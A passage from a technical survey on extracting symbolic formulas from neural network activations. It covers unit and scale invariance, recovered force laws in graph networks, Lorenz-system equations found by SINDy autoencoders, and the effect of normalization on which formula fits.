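Interval scales, where the zero can shift as well as the unit, allow even fewer formulas. According to *Functional equations stemming from 'scientific laws'* (Candeal, 2023), when the inputs have independent interval scales, each allowed formula is a multiple of just one input, plus a constant. A product xy fails because adding 1 to x adds y to the product, and that change can't be determined from the product alone. A sum fails for the same reason as before.

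Sums become possible when the inputs share a scale. In *On scientific laws without dimensional constants* (1986), Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum examined twelve combinations of scale types and found more general laws when the inputs' scales no longer had to change independently. Falmagne and Narens show that if a law combines a separate function of each of two inputs, a and b, then separate ratio scales allow only a product of powers, such as a^θ b^δ, while a shared ratio scale also allows a sum such as τa^θ + ψb^θ.

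They apply this to an experiment by Misha Pavel, in which a listener tried to detect a faint click masked by a burst of noise. If the click's intensity x and the noise's intensity n have separate scales, the chance of detection at a given delay can depend only on a ratio of the form x/n^δ. If they share a scale, a sum of powers is also possible. Under the ratio form, the click intensity needed for a given detection rate is a straight line when plotted against the noise intensity, with both in decibels. Pavel's results followed straight lines, which is difficult to reconcile with the sum. Reasoning about the scales had narrowed the choice to two forms, so a modest amount of data could decide between them.

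These theorems rule out too much when applied directly to a network. Two ReLU activations have independent ratio scales, so a law relating them to a third could only be a product of powers, but the next layer computes a weighted sum. Between two consecutive linear maps, each coordinate can be rescaled and shifted, so a law could involve only one coordinate at a time. The network's own formulas break both rules because they contain weights, which change with the units, and the theorems assume that a law has no such constants.

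### Rozeboom's objection

Rozeboom (1962) had already challenged Luce on this assumption in *The untenability of Luce's principle*, objecting that constants in a law can absorb a change of scale. For example, the activity of a radioactive sample is proportional to e^(−t/τ). Activity and time both have ratio scales, so Luce's theorem would seem to require a power law. But τ is also a time. If t is 5 minutes and τ is 10 minutes, switching to seconds changes them to 300 and 600, and t/τ remains 0.5. Constants with units can make any other function dimensionally consistent in the same way, as they did with the arcsine formula for kinetic energy.

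Luce's principle lets a law's parameters change, but it doesn't specify whether a constant such as τ counts as a parameter. If τ counts, the principle allows every function; otherwise, it rules out the law of radioactive decay. Falmagne and Narens report that Luce acknowledged the ambiguity in a reply published the same year. The restriction to power laws still holds for laws without such constants, but a theorist now has to justify assuming that a law has none. Narens writes in *On Subjective Intensity and Its Measurement* (1997) that Luce's revised theory of 1990 starts from the structure of the attributes that people measure rather than from the numbers.

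Falmagne and Narens instead treat a law as a family of formulas, one for each choice of scales, and require that all the formulas agree on which inputs give the same output. The formulas can include constants that convert with the units. Falmagne and Doble (2016), in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, derive several laws from a condition of this kind and some weak extra assumptions, including Beer's law, by which light fades exponentially as it passes through an absorbing substance. The extra assumptions are needed because agreement between scales alone doesn't determine the form of the law.

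Rozeboom's objection is decisive for activations because a formula fitted to them nearly always has free constants, and each can be rescaled to offset a change in the units of the activation it multiplies. Physicists can measure τ independently, but these constants stand in for weights, which change whenever someone reparameterizes the network.

### Passive and active symmetries

Physicists distinguish changing the description of a system from changing the system itself. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) brings this distinction into machine learning. A passive symmetry arises from the investigator's choice of how to represent the data, such as the units or axes. It holds exactly and needs no experiment to establish it. An active symmetry is a fact about the world that an experiment could refute, such as the laws of motion being the same in different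 places.

A double pendulum whose parts are joined by springs illustrates the difference. Rotating the coordinate axes changes nothing physical, as long as one converts every relevant vector, including gravity, to the new axes. Rotating the pendulum itself generally changes its motion, because gravity still points down. The exception is a rotation about the vertical, which changes only the direction of the motion.

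Units give rise to the most familiar passive symmetry. Suppose that the time T a mass m takes to fall from a height h depends only on m, h and the gravitational acceleration g. The only combination with the units of time is √(h/g), so

$$T = \alpha\sqrt{h/g}$$

for some pure number α, and the mass can't matter. Villar and colleagues stress that this argument needs a complete list of the relevant quantities. If we forgot g, we could build no time at all from a mass and a height, which would show that something was missing. A formula over activations gives no such warning when a relevant activation is absent.

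Their main experiment shows that leaving out one constant can make the correct formula impossible to reach. They simulated the intensity of a hot object's radiation, which depends on the wavelength λ, the object's temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k. The only formula these four can form with the right units is a multiple of ckT/λ⁴, which is wrong at short wavelengths, where it grows without limit. Max Planck's correct law contains a further constant, h. With h included, the intensity can be ckT/λ⁴ times any function of hc/(λkT).

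Villar and colleagues let a program add one constant with unknown units and an unknown value. The exponents of the kilogram, metre, second and kelvin could each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 81 possible units. The fitted constant was 1.61 × 10⁵² kg⁻¹ m⁻¹ s⁻¹ K⁻¹. The combination ck/h² has the same units and a value of about 9.4 × 10⁵¹, so the program had nearly rediscovered Planck's constant. Its predictions were also better than those of an ordinary neural network without unit constraints. This is a toy problem with a known answer, but it shows that units can remain useful when there is one unknown constant, whereas a neural network has a separate constant for every connection.

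A similar loophole exists for rotations. Villar and colleagues also trained models of the double pendulum that had to give the same predictions however the axes were rotated. One model wasn't given the direction of gravity but could learn one unknown vector, and the learned vector matched gravity's direction to within 0.00016 radians. Again, the constraint identified a real missing quantity because only one was missing. In a residual stream, the first coordinate h₁ equals the dot product e₁ · h, where e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). If e₁ rotates with the stream, the dot product stays the same. Any formula over coordinates becomes independent of the axes once we allow one constant vector for each coordinate it uses. The rows of the weight matrices that read from the stream are constant vectors of this kind.

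Reparameterizing a network resembles a passive symmetry because it is exact and leaves the function the same, but it is exact only if the weights change along with the activations. A researcher who fits a formula to recorded activations leaves out the weights, apart from whatever traces of them end up in the fitted constants. The list of relevant quantities is then incomplete, a problem Villar and colleagues warn about. They also point out that a list of d features is not usually a vector in the physicist's sense, which requires all the numbers to have the same units and the axes to be able to rotate. The residual stream of an RMSNorm model meets these conditions, but a layer of ReLU units doesn't.

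### How much selection is lost

The velocity example gives a rough size for the loss. With a velocity v₀, a length x, a time t and the operations + and /, there are 237 trees of up to five symbols, and 14 of them are velocities. Replacing the three variables with activations a, b and c gives the same 237 trees. How many remain depends on the units we assign:

| Units of the three variables | Unit of the result | Trees that pass |
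|---|---|---|
| Velocity, length and time | Velocity | 14 |
| A separate unit for each | Same as a | 9 |
| One shared unit | Same as a | 93 |
| All pure numbers | Pure number | 237 |
| Any units, with a free constant for each variable and the result | Any | 237 |

If each activation has its own unit and the formula has no constants, only nine of the 237 trees pass, and all nine reduce to a, 2a or 3a. This filter rules out any relation between different activations, including the ones that the network computes. Giving all activations the same unit excludes more than half of the trees, and would suit coordinates read directly from the residual stream if the formula contained no constants with units. For GELU activations, or for any formula with free constants, all 237 trees pass.

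Going from 14 trees to 237 loses log₂(237/14), or about 4 bits, of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The loss grows with tree length. Among trees of exactly five symbols, 11 out of 216 are velocities, so the loss is 4.3 bits. Among trees of seven symbols, 75 out of 3,240 are, and the loss is 5.4 bits.

More candidates mean more chances for a wrong formula to fit by luck. If each of m wrong formulas has a probability p of fitting the sample, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one fits is

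$$1-(1-p)^m .$$

Different trees can compute the same function, so counting functions is fairer. The 237 trees give 100 different functions, and the 14 velocities give 7. Suppose that one function is right and that each wrong one has a 1 percent chance of fitting. With units, there are 6 wrong functions and a 6 percent chance that at least one fits. Without units, there are 99 wrong functions, and the chance rises to 63 percent.

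More data can make up for this. If each extra data point halves the chance that a wrong function still fits, about four more points bring the risk back down to 6 percent. For such short formulas and clean data, losing units is a modest handicap. It becomes more serious when the variables have to be chosen from a wide layer. With 1,000 activations to choose from, there are 8 billion five-symbol trees. Even if each had a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting by luck, we should expect about eight to fit.

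The calculation assumes that the right formula is among the candidates, that the program tries them all, and that every wrong one is equally likely to fit. None of these assumptions quite holds in practice. Wrong formulas tend to succeed together. For example, v₀ + x/t and 2x/t give nearly the same value whenever v₀ is close to x/t. This dependence can make the chance that at least one wrong formula fits lower than calculated, though the chance can never exceed mp. Free constants increase the chance because they raise p. For example, a straight line with two free constants fits any two points with different x-values.

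### Physical data without units

AI Feynman removes the units from physical data. While the program is running, the data are in the same position as activations, because there is no dimensional reason to choose one formula over another.

But the program can ignore units because someone has already used them to choose which groups to form. In the velocity law, this grouping replaced three inputs with one, s = v₀t/x, and made vt/x the target. Using only s, + and /, there are 11 trees of up to five symbols, down from 237. They include all seven functions that passed the unit test in the original variables and only one other, 1/s, which stands for the valid but longer formula x²/(v₀t²).

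A researcher can also turn three activations into pure numbers, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. This replaces the three old variables with three new ones, so the program still has 237 trees to search.

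## What formulas have come out of networks whose internal axes were arbitrary?

Researchers have extracted correct physical laws from inside neural networks, but the laws are usually written along axes that no physicist would have chosen. In the best-studied cases we already know the true law, so we can check how much of a recovered formula describes the physical system, how much reflects the network's choice of axes, and how much is error.

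### Networks that learn forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, simulated four or eight particles that attract or repel one another and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. In these networks, an edge network takes the properties of two particles, such as their masses, charges and positions, and outputs a vector of activations called a message. A node network then takes the sum of the messages arriving at a particle, along with the particle's own properties, and outputs its acceleration. Forces on a particle add up in the same way in Newtonian mechanics, but the training data contained only accelerations, not forces.

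Splitting the problem in two makes symbolic regression feasible. If each part had a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once would cover 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches would cover two billion formulas. When Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on the raw data, without a network, they found only meaningless formulas that fitted poorly.

They also explain why the messages should resemble forces. Let f₁, f₂, … be the true forces on a particle with properties v, and let e₁, e₂, … be the messages it receives. Ignore mass for now, and suppose that the node network φ gives the right net force for any number of neighbours:

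$$\varphi(v,\; e_1+e_2+\dots) = f_1+f_2+\dots$$

With a single neighbour this becomes φ(v, e₁) = f₁. Substituting this for each force gives

$$\varphi(v,\; e_1+e_2+\dots) = \varphi(v,e_1)+\varphi(v,e_2)+\dots$$

A continuous function that turns sums into sums in this way is a linear map, so φ(v, e) = M(v)e for some matrix M(v). If the messages have as many components as the forces and M(v) is invertible, then

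$$e_k = M(v)^{-1} f_k .$$

Each message is therefore a linear transformation of the true force. Cranmer and colleagues call the messages "mathematical rotations of the true vectors", which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, but M(v) can stretch and skew the force, and it can differ for each receiving particle.

In practice the messages can also be shifted. In a simulation with four particles, each particle receives three messages, so adding 0.1 to every message adds 0.3 to the sum, which the node network can then subtract. This is the freedom between two linear maps, since the last step of the edge network and the first step of the node network are both linear, with only a sum between them.

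### How well the messages match the forces

Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions of the network. The standard version had 100 message components, and the bottleneck version had two or three, to match the number of spatial dimensions. The other two had many components but a penalty that favoured compact messages. One used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the components. The other used a KL penalty, which grows as the components' distribution departs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

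In each network they took the two or three most important message components, usually those with the highest variance, and fitted each one with a linear combination of the true force components. The table gives the R² of these fits:

| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
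| 1/r force, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r force, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r² force, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² force, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

For springs in two dimensions, R² was 0.032 in the standard network and 1.000 in the bottleneck network, although the two predicted accelerations almost equally well, with average errors of 0.047 and 0.046. R² was probably low in the standard network because a linear map from 100 numbers to two ignores at least 98 independent directions, and the edge network can output anything in those directions. Some combination of the 100 components should still give the force, but the components with the highest variance need not be part of it.

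Picking components by variance is also risky because their scales are arbitrary. Dividing one component by 100, and adjusting the weights that are applied to it to compensate, would move it to the bottom of the variance ranking.

### Reading a recovered message

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four particles in two dimensions, using their program SymTorch. For springs and a bottleneck network, they recovered this formula for one of the two messages (with rounded constants):

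$$\text{message}_1 = \left(\frac1r-0.9995\right)(1.856\,\Delta x+0.886\,\Delta y)+0.032$$

Here Δx and Δy are the differences between the two particles' coordinates, and r is the distance between them. The simulated springs have a natural length of 1, and the force on the first particle is

$$f = 2\left(\frac1r-1\right)(\Delta x,\ \Delta y).$$

The message is therefore about 0.93 times the x component of the force plus 0.44 times the y component, plus 0.032. This is the force along an axis about 25 degrees from the x axis, with a slightly different scale and a shifted zero. Another network could have a different angle, scale and zero and make the same predictions. The 0.9995 doesn't depend on the axes, because it gives the natural length of the spring.

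The arbitrary axes make the formula longer. For one message in a network trained on the 1/r² force, the search found these formulas, where m₂ is the mass of the other particle and b and c are fitted constants:

| Formula | Nodes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| c m₂Δx/r³ + b | 14 | 0.0513 |
| c m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ + b | 16 | 0.0260 |
| c m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + b | 18 | 0.0128 |

The program chose the last formula, which has 18 nodes. Ten of them express m₂Δx/r³, with r³ written as r·r·r. Of the other eight, two set the scale, four set the direction of the axis and two set the zero. If this axis had pointed along x, the 14-node formula would have been enough.

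The direction of the axis can affect which formula a program selects. In a two-dimensional 1/r² network that Cranmer and colleagues trained, the message axis was only about 7 degrees from the y axis. The formula −142m₂Δy/r³ has 12 nodes and an error of 160, while a 20-node formula that also includes Δx has an error of 18. The usual score divides the drop in log error by the added length. The short formula scores higher, at 0.44 against 0.42, despite its much larger error. For the 1/r force, the axis was about 16 degrees from the x axis, and the formula with both components scored higher.

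### How often the law came out

Tan and colleagues added a fifth version of the network, which starts with many message components and removes those with the lowest variance during training. The table shows for how many of the two messages they recovered the right form of the law:

| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 penalty | KL penalty | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
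| 1/r force | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r² force | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Springs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

In the earlier experiments, Cranmer and colleagues recovered the law in all eight simulations with a bottleneck, six with the L1 penalty, four with the KL penalty and none with the standard network. Limiting the number of message components helps, although it doesn't determine their direction.

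The counts are generous because Tan and colleagues accept formulas that contain only one of Δx and Δy. In the standard network, for example, both spring messages contained Δy but not Δx. Each has the right form, but together they give only one component of the force, so the other must be elsewhere among the 100 message components.

An inaccurate network can also yield the right form of a law. The KL network's average error on springs was 7.29, compared with 0.16 for the bottleneck network, but both of its messages had the right form. One contained Δx and the other Δy, so the network's axes happened to line up with those of the simulation.

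### Force or acceleration?

The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces contain the mass of the other particle, m₂, but not the mass of the receiving particle, m₁, although the true force is proportional to both. Tan and colleagues explain that the network can account for m₁ in two ways. The edge network can compute forces, and the node network then divides their sum by m₁. Or the edge network can compute accelerations directly, and the node network only outputs their sum. Both give the same predictions, so the data can't determine which one a network should use.

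This is an example of a matrix M(v) that depends on the receiving particle. The spring formula shows that networks can differ in whether their messages represent forces or accelerations. A spring's force doesn't depend on the masses, so the acceleration it causes is proportional to 1/m₁. The recovered spring message doesn't contain m₁, so it is a force. The messages for the 1/r² law don't contain m₁ either, but in that case this makes them accelerations. Both times, the edge network computed the quantity that doesn't depend on m₁, perhaps because it is simpler to learn.

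Cranmer and colleagues recovered a formula without m₁ from their bottleneck network for the 1/r² force in three dimensions, yet the R² table gives 0.994 for the match between that network's messages and the "true force". They drew the masses from such a wide distribution that accelerations would match forces with an R² of only about 0.37, if the masses were independent of everything else. The "true force" had therefore most likely been divided by m₁ too, so the high R² doesn't show that the messages were forces rather than accelerations.

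Units would show whether a message is a force or an acceleration. Force is measured in newtons and acceleration in metres per second squared, and a newton is one kilogram metre per second squared. If we knew that a message was in newtons, we could tell that Gm₂Δx/r³, which has units of acceleration, was missing a factor of mass. But a message is an activation and has no units, and the masses and distances in these simulations had none either.

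### Formulas that cancel the freedom

The arbitrary scale of a message matters less when a formula for the node network accompanies it. Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a problem without a known law. They predicted how much denser than average a simulated universe is around each clump of dark matter, known as a halo, from the halos nearby. With the L1 penalty, only one message component varied noticeably. They combined the formulas for the two parts of the network into

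$$\delta_i = C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

where δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, the M's are masses and rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos. After they refitted the constants to the data, the average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The summed message eᵢ still has an arbitrary scale. Doubling C₅ and multiplying C₆ by about 1.03 halves eᵢ, and halving C₂ and C₃ then restores the same prediction. The predicted density is therefore fixed even though one of the seven constants is arbitrary. The formula was also more accurate than the network on unfamiliar data. When both were fitted without the densest fifth of the halos, the formula's error on those halos was 0.089 and the network's was 0.142.

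The zero of energy in physics is similarly arbitrary. Cranmer and colleagues trained another network to predict motion by computing an energy for each pair of particles. For charged particles, they recovered the energy formula 0.0019q₁q₂/r, plus a few terms that depend on the charges but not on the distance r. These extra terms don't affect the motion, because only changes in energy with position produce forces.

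### Two ways to write the Lorenz system with seven terms

The Lorenz system, which comes from atmospheric modelling, is a common test for programs that search for equations. It has three variables, and a dot means a rate of change over time:

$$\dot z_1=\sigma(z_2-z_1),\qquad \dot z_2=z_1(\rho-z_3)-z_2,\qquad \dot z_3=z_1z_2-\beta z_3$$

The usual constants are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Multiplying out the brackets gives seven terms. The solutions are chaotic and trace a shape with two lobes.

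Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, hid this system in 128 measurements, each a mixture of the three variables and their cubes. They trained an autoencoder to compress the measurements to three coordinates and reconstruct them. At the same time, a method called SINDy looked for equations for the three coordinates. It writes each rate of change as a sum of candidate terms, here 20 per equation, and deletes terms with small coefficients during training. The best of their shortest models was

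$$\dot z_1=-10.0z_1-10.9z_2,\qquad \dot z_2=-0.9z_2+9.6z_1z_3,\qquad \dot z_3=-7.1-2.7z_3-3.1z_1z_2.$$

This also has seven terms, but not the same seven. The second equation has no z₁ term, and the third has gained a constant. The difference comes from the zero of z₃. Starting from the true system, let z₃ = u₃ + ρ. The second and third equations become

$$\dot z_2=z_1(\rho-u_3-\rho)-z_2=-z_1u_3-z_2,\qquad \dot u_3=z_1z_2-\beta u_3-\beta\rho.$$

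The constant −βρ has replaced the term ρz₁, so there are again seven terms, in the pattern that the autoencoder found. Any other shift of z₃ gives eight terms, because both the z₁ term and the constant remain. Preferring the shortest system therefore reduces the infinitely many possible zero points for z₃ to two, but gives no reason to pick one over the other.

Champion and colleagues chose a shift and a rescaling that turn their model into

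$$\dot z_1=-10.0z_1+10.0z_2,\qquad \dot z_2=27.7z_1-0.9z_2-5.5z_1z_3,\qquad \dot z_3=-2.7z_3+5.5z_1z_2.$$

All the coefficients are now close to the true ones except the two 5.5s, which should be 1. These depend on the scale. If z₁ and z₂ are a times the new variables u₁ and u₂, and z₃ is c times u₃, the true system becomes

$$\dot u_1=\sigma(u_2-u_1),\qquad \dot u_2=\rho u_1-u_2-c\,u_1u_3,\qquad \dot u_3=\frac{a^2}{c}\,u_1u_2-\beta u_3.$$

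Only the coefficients of the two products change. Setting both a and c to 5.5 gives the 5.5s in the model.

They could choose this change of variables only because they already knew the Lorenz system. Someone investigating an unknown system would have stopped at the first set of equations, with no reason to prefer the second.

### When a threshold deletes a true term

SINDy's way of removing terms depends on the arbitrary scale. Champion and colleagues permanently deleted any term whose coefficient was smaller than 0.1 in size, checking every 500 passes through the data. Suppose the autoencoder had produced a third coordinate 20 times as large, so that z₃ = 0.05u₃. The true equations would then be

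$$\dot z_2=28z_1-z_2-0.05z_1u_3,\qquad \dot u_3=20z_1z_2-\tfrac83u_3.$$

The term 0.05z₁u₃ contributes as much as z₁z₃ did, because u₃ is 20 times as large as z₃. But 0.05 is below the threshold, so SINDy would delete the term. The first two equations would then be linear, and their solutions would grow more than 100,000-fold in each unit of time instead of staying on the two lobes.

Training slightly encourages this problem because it penalises large coefficients. Enlarging the coordinates shrinks the coefficients of products, and the decoder can undo the enlargement. The effect was limited in the model shown here, since the smallest coefficient of a product was 3.1. Comparing the threshold with each term's typical size, rather than its coefficient, would remove the dependence on scale.

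Ten training runs used the same data and settings but different starting weights. Two ended with seven terms, two with ten, one with eleven and five with fifteen or more. The ten-term models had the lowest errors. In one of them, the equations left 0.03 percent of the variance in the coordinates' rates of change unexplained, compared with 0.07 percent for the seven-term model. Champion and colleagues highlighted the seven-term model because it was shorter and both errors were very low.

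### A check that works in any axes

A quantity that stays the same under every allowed change offers a better comparison than the number of terms. Imagine a small cloud of starting points that all follow the Lorenz equations. Its volume shrinks at a rate that we can find by differentiating each equation with respect to its own variable and adding the results:

$$-\sigma-1-\beta=-13.67.$$

Rotating, stretching or shifting the axes multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the rate at which volumes shrink. In the seven-term model before any change of variables, this rate is −10.0 − 0.9 − 2.7 = −13.6, which is almost exactly right. This check doesn't require guessing which shift or scale the autoencoder used, but it can only reject a model, because different systems can shrink volumes at the same rate.

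### Six terms, but a different system

The number of terms can also fall below that of the true law. Bakarji, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders*, gave their network only the first Lorenz variable, as a series of values over a short stretch of time. In theory, such a series contains enough information to reconstruct the whole system. They also required the first internal coordinate to equal the measured variable, which fixes its scale and zero. The network found

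$$\dot z_1=-16z_1+2.5z_2z_3,\qquad \dot z_2=8z_2-16z_1z_3,\qquad \dot z_3=8z_2^2-1.4z_3^2.$$

This system has six terms, one fewer than the original, but four of them are nonlinear, compared with two in the original. Its solutions also trace two lobes. Bakarji and colleagues describe the shape as almost a scaled and shifted copy of the original.

The six-term system is not the Lorenz system in different coordinates. The Lorenz system has three points at which all the rates of change are zero, while the six-term system has five. One of the five is the origin. For the others, the first two equations require z₃² = 3.2 and the third then gives z₂² = 0.56, so the two possible signs of z₃ and the two of z₂ give four points. No invertible change of coordinates can change the number of such points. The six-term system is also shorter than the Lorenz equations that generated the data, so the shortest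 equations are not always the true ones.

Bakarji and colleagues note that the coordinates and equations may not be unique. They also found that training from random starting coefficients didn't always produce a two-lobed shape. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) addresses a separate weakness of these methods by adding a network that estimates the measurement noise.

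### Dense equations and cubic terms

Tan and colleagues made the Lorenz problem simpler by mixing the three variables linearly into ten measurements. A linear encoder reduced these to three coordinates, and a small ReLU network learned their rates of change. There was no penalty for equations with many terms, so nothing encouraged the encoder to find axes in which the law is short. Symbolic regression on the ReLU network gave three equations. With its brackets multiplied out, the second is

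$$\dot x_1=8.64-4.46x_0+16.31x_1+8.72x_2-0.34x_0x_1-0.005x_2^2-0.01x_1x_2^2.$$

In this form, the three equations have 26 terms in total. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences from the true equations to the arbitrary coordinates and to the ReLU network's failure to learn the dynamics exactly. Algebra can partly separate these two causes.

Suppose each true variable is a weighted sum of the new coordinates plus a constant. A product of two true variables, such as z₁z₂, then becomes a sum of terms that each multiply at most two new coordinates. Converting the rates of change to the new axes only takes weighted sums of the equations, which can't produce higher powers. The Lorenz system therefore remains quadratic in any axes that a linear encoder can produce. Each of its three equations can have up to ten terms, because that is the maximum for a quadratic in three variables, so arbitrary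 axes could easily account for nearly 30 terms in total.

However, they can't account for the three cubic terms in the recovered equations. One is −0.01x₁x₂² in the second equation, and the other two, −0.007x₀x₁² and −0.007x₀x₁x₂, are in the third. All three must be fitting error, and they aren't necessarily small. When x₂ is 20, the cubic term in the second equation cancels about a quarter of the linear term 16.31x₁.

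The quadratic terms also contain errors. With the value of β used in this simulation, volumes should shrink at a rate of 13.7 everywhere. In the recovered equations, the rate depends on position: at x₀ = x₂ = 0, it falls from about 15 when x₁ is −2 to about 7 when x₁ is 2. This is probably because all the training data came from a single trajectory, which stays close to a thin, nearly flat surface. Many different equations agree on this surface but disagree away from it.

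Despite these errors, the equations predicted well. On later parts of the same trajectory, their mean squared error was 15.7 and the ReLU network's was 8.2, while the variance of the data was about 8,600. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, the equations had a much lower error than the ReLU network. A formula can therefore have the wrong form and still generalize better than the network it came from.

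### A pendulum fixes its own scale

The pendulum has less of this freedom than the Lorenz system because its equation contains a sine. Champion and colleagues simulated videos of a pendulum whose angle z obeys z̈ = −sin z, where two dots mean acceleration. If the autoencoder used a coordinate u equal to half the angle, the law would become ü = −½ sin(2u). SINDy's candidate terms included sin u but not sin 2u, so this law would have been harder to express. Five of their ten training runs recovered the correct equation.

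In *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants*, Gao and Kutz (2022) applied a related method to a real pendulum. From 390 frames of a 14-second recording, they estimated the acceleration due to gravity as 9.876 metres per second squared, close to the usual value of about 9.8. Both units come from outside the network. The seconds come from the timing of the frames, and the metres have to come from the length of the pendulum, because its motion depends only on gravity divided by length.

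### Replacing layers of a language model

No known law describes what a language model's MLP layers compute, so Tan and colleagues judged their formulas by substituting them for the layers and seeing how the model was affected. Each of the 28 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, which the researchers compressed to 32 and eight before fitting the formulas. They then ranked the layers by how much replacing each one harmed the model, and replaced them in order from least harm to most.

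Two controls help to show where the damage comes from. In one, they removed the MLP layers entirely. In the other, they compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but kept the original MLP in between. The table shows how much each change raised the model's perplexity from its original value of 10.79:

| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression with the original MLP | MLP removed |
|---|---|---|---|
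| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Replacing up to three layers with formulas raised perplexity about as much as compression alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the loss. But removing a single layer entirely raised perplexity by only 0.57, and using formulas instead avoided only about a fifth of that increase. The formulas may closely imitate a compressed layer that does little of what the original did.

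When four or more layers were replaced, the formulas gave better predictions than the compressed MLPs they were meant to imitate. With seven or more, even removing the MLPs gave better predictions than compressing them. A lower perplexity therefore doesn't mean that a formula matches its MLP closely. The short formulas may do better because they react less strongly than the MLPs to the unusual inputs that earlier replacements create.

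The formulas also failed badly in the second layer. Compressing that layer on its own raised perplexity by 4.8, but replacing it with formulas raised perplexity by 1,982. Averages over the easiest layers leave out such failures, because the worst layers are ranked last.

Replacing four layers made the model 9.8 percent faster and cut its memory use by 10.7 percent, almost the same gains as removing those layers. Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven replaced layers offer some of the best combinations of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. But in their measurements, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was faster and had lower perplexity than the versions with six and seven replaced layers.

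Compressing to principal components keeps the directions along which activations vary most, which aren't necessarily those that matter most to the model's predictions. Tan and colleagues tested different numbers of output components and found that adding more lowered perplexity at first and then raised it, so keeping more of the layer's true output sometimes made the predictions worse.

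## How does the choice of normalization change which formula fits?

Researchers usually rescale, centre or rotate recorded activations before fitting a formula to them. This normalization of the data is separate from the network's own normalization layers. The same activations can give a formula with one term under one normalization and four terms under another. Some normalizations also create exact equations that would hold even in an untrained network.

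### The common choices

Whitening is principal component analysis (PCA) followed by a rescaling that makes the data vary equally in every direction. The table compares these two with the other common choices.

| Normalization | What it removes | What it keeps | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The numbers as recorded | Nothing |
| Dividing each coordinate by its largest absolute value | The scale of each coordinate | Its zero, and ratios between its values | Dependence on one extreme value |
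| Z-scoring: subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation | The scale and zero of each coordinate | Correlations between coordinates | Dependence on the sample's means and spreads |
| Dividing each vector by its length | The size of each vector | Its direction | An equation: the squares of the coordinates sum to 1 |
| PCA, keeping every component | The original axes and zero | Distances between vectors | Axes that depend on the sample |
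| Whitening | All scales and correlations | Whatever survives any invertible matrix | Equal weight for every direction, including noise |
| Logarithms | Nothing, but a change of scale becomes a shift | The order of the values | Curvature if the zero is in the wrong place |

Dividing each variable by its largest value hardly changes the form of a product. If y = x₁x₂ and the largest values of x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 8, the formula becomes 80u₁u₂, where u₁ = x₁/10 and u₂ = x₂/8, and it still has one term. The sum x₁ + x₂ becomes 10u₁ + 8u₂, which has seven nodes in its expression tree instead of three. If one unusual token raises the largest x₁ to 1,000, all the other values of u₁ shrink to 0.01 or less.

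Dividing each vector by its length can make the right formula impossible to find. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). If the target is the product of the original coordinates, it is 12 for the first and 48 for the second, but a formula can give only one answer for (0.6, 0.8). Losing the length matters less for a formula about what a transformer block computes, because the block takes only a normalized copy of the residual stream as input.

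### Centring a product

Z-scoring can change the form of a formula as well as its constants. Suppose x₁ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and x₂ has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Then x₁ = 2z₁ + 3 and x₂ = z₂ + 5, so

$$x_1x_2 = 2z_1z_2 + 10z_1 + 3z_2 + 15.$$

One term has become four. SINDy needs all four because it can't use brackets. A program that can use them can write (2z₁ + 3)(z₂ + 5), which has nine nodes instead of three.

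Z-scoring also makes a search more likely to pick a wrong formula. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, the variances of 2z₁z₂, 10z₁ and 3z₂ are 4, 100 and 9, so the linear formula 10z₁ + 3z₂ + 15 explains 109/113 of the variance, or 96 percent. It has nine nodes, the same as the exact formula. In the original variables, the linear formula is 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 15, which also has nine nodes, but the exact formula has only three. If the researcher z-scores y too, the linear formula shrinks to seven nodes and the exact one grows to eleven. A search that favours short formulas could then return the linear formula instead of the exact one.

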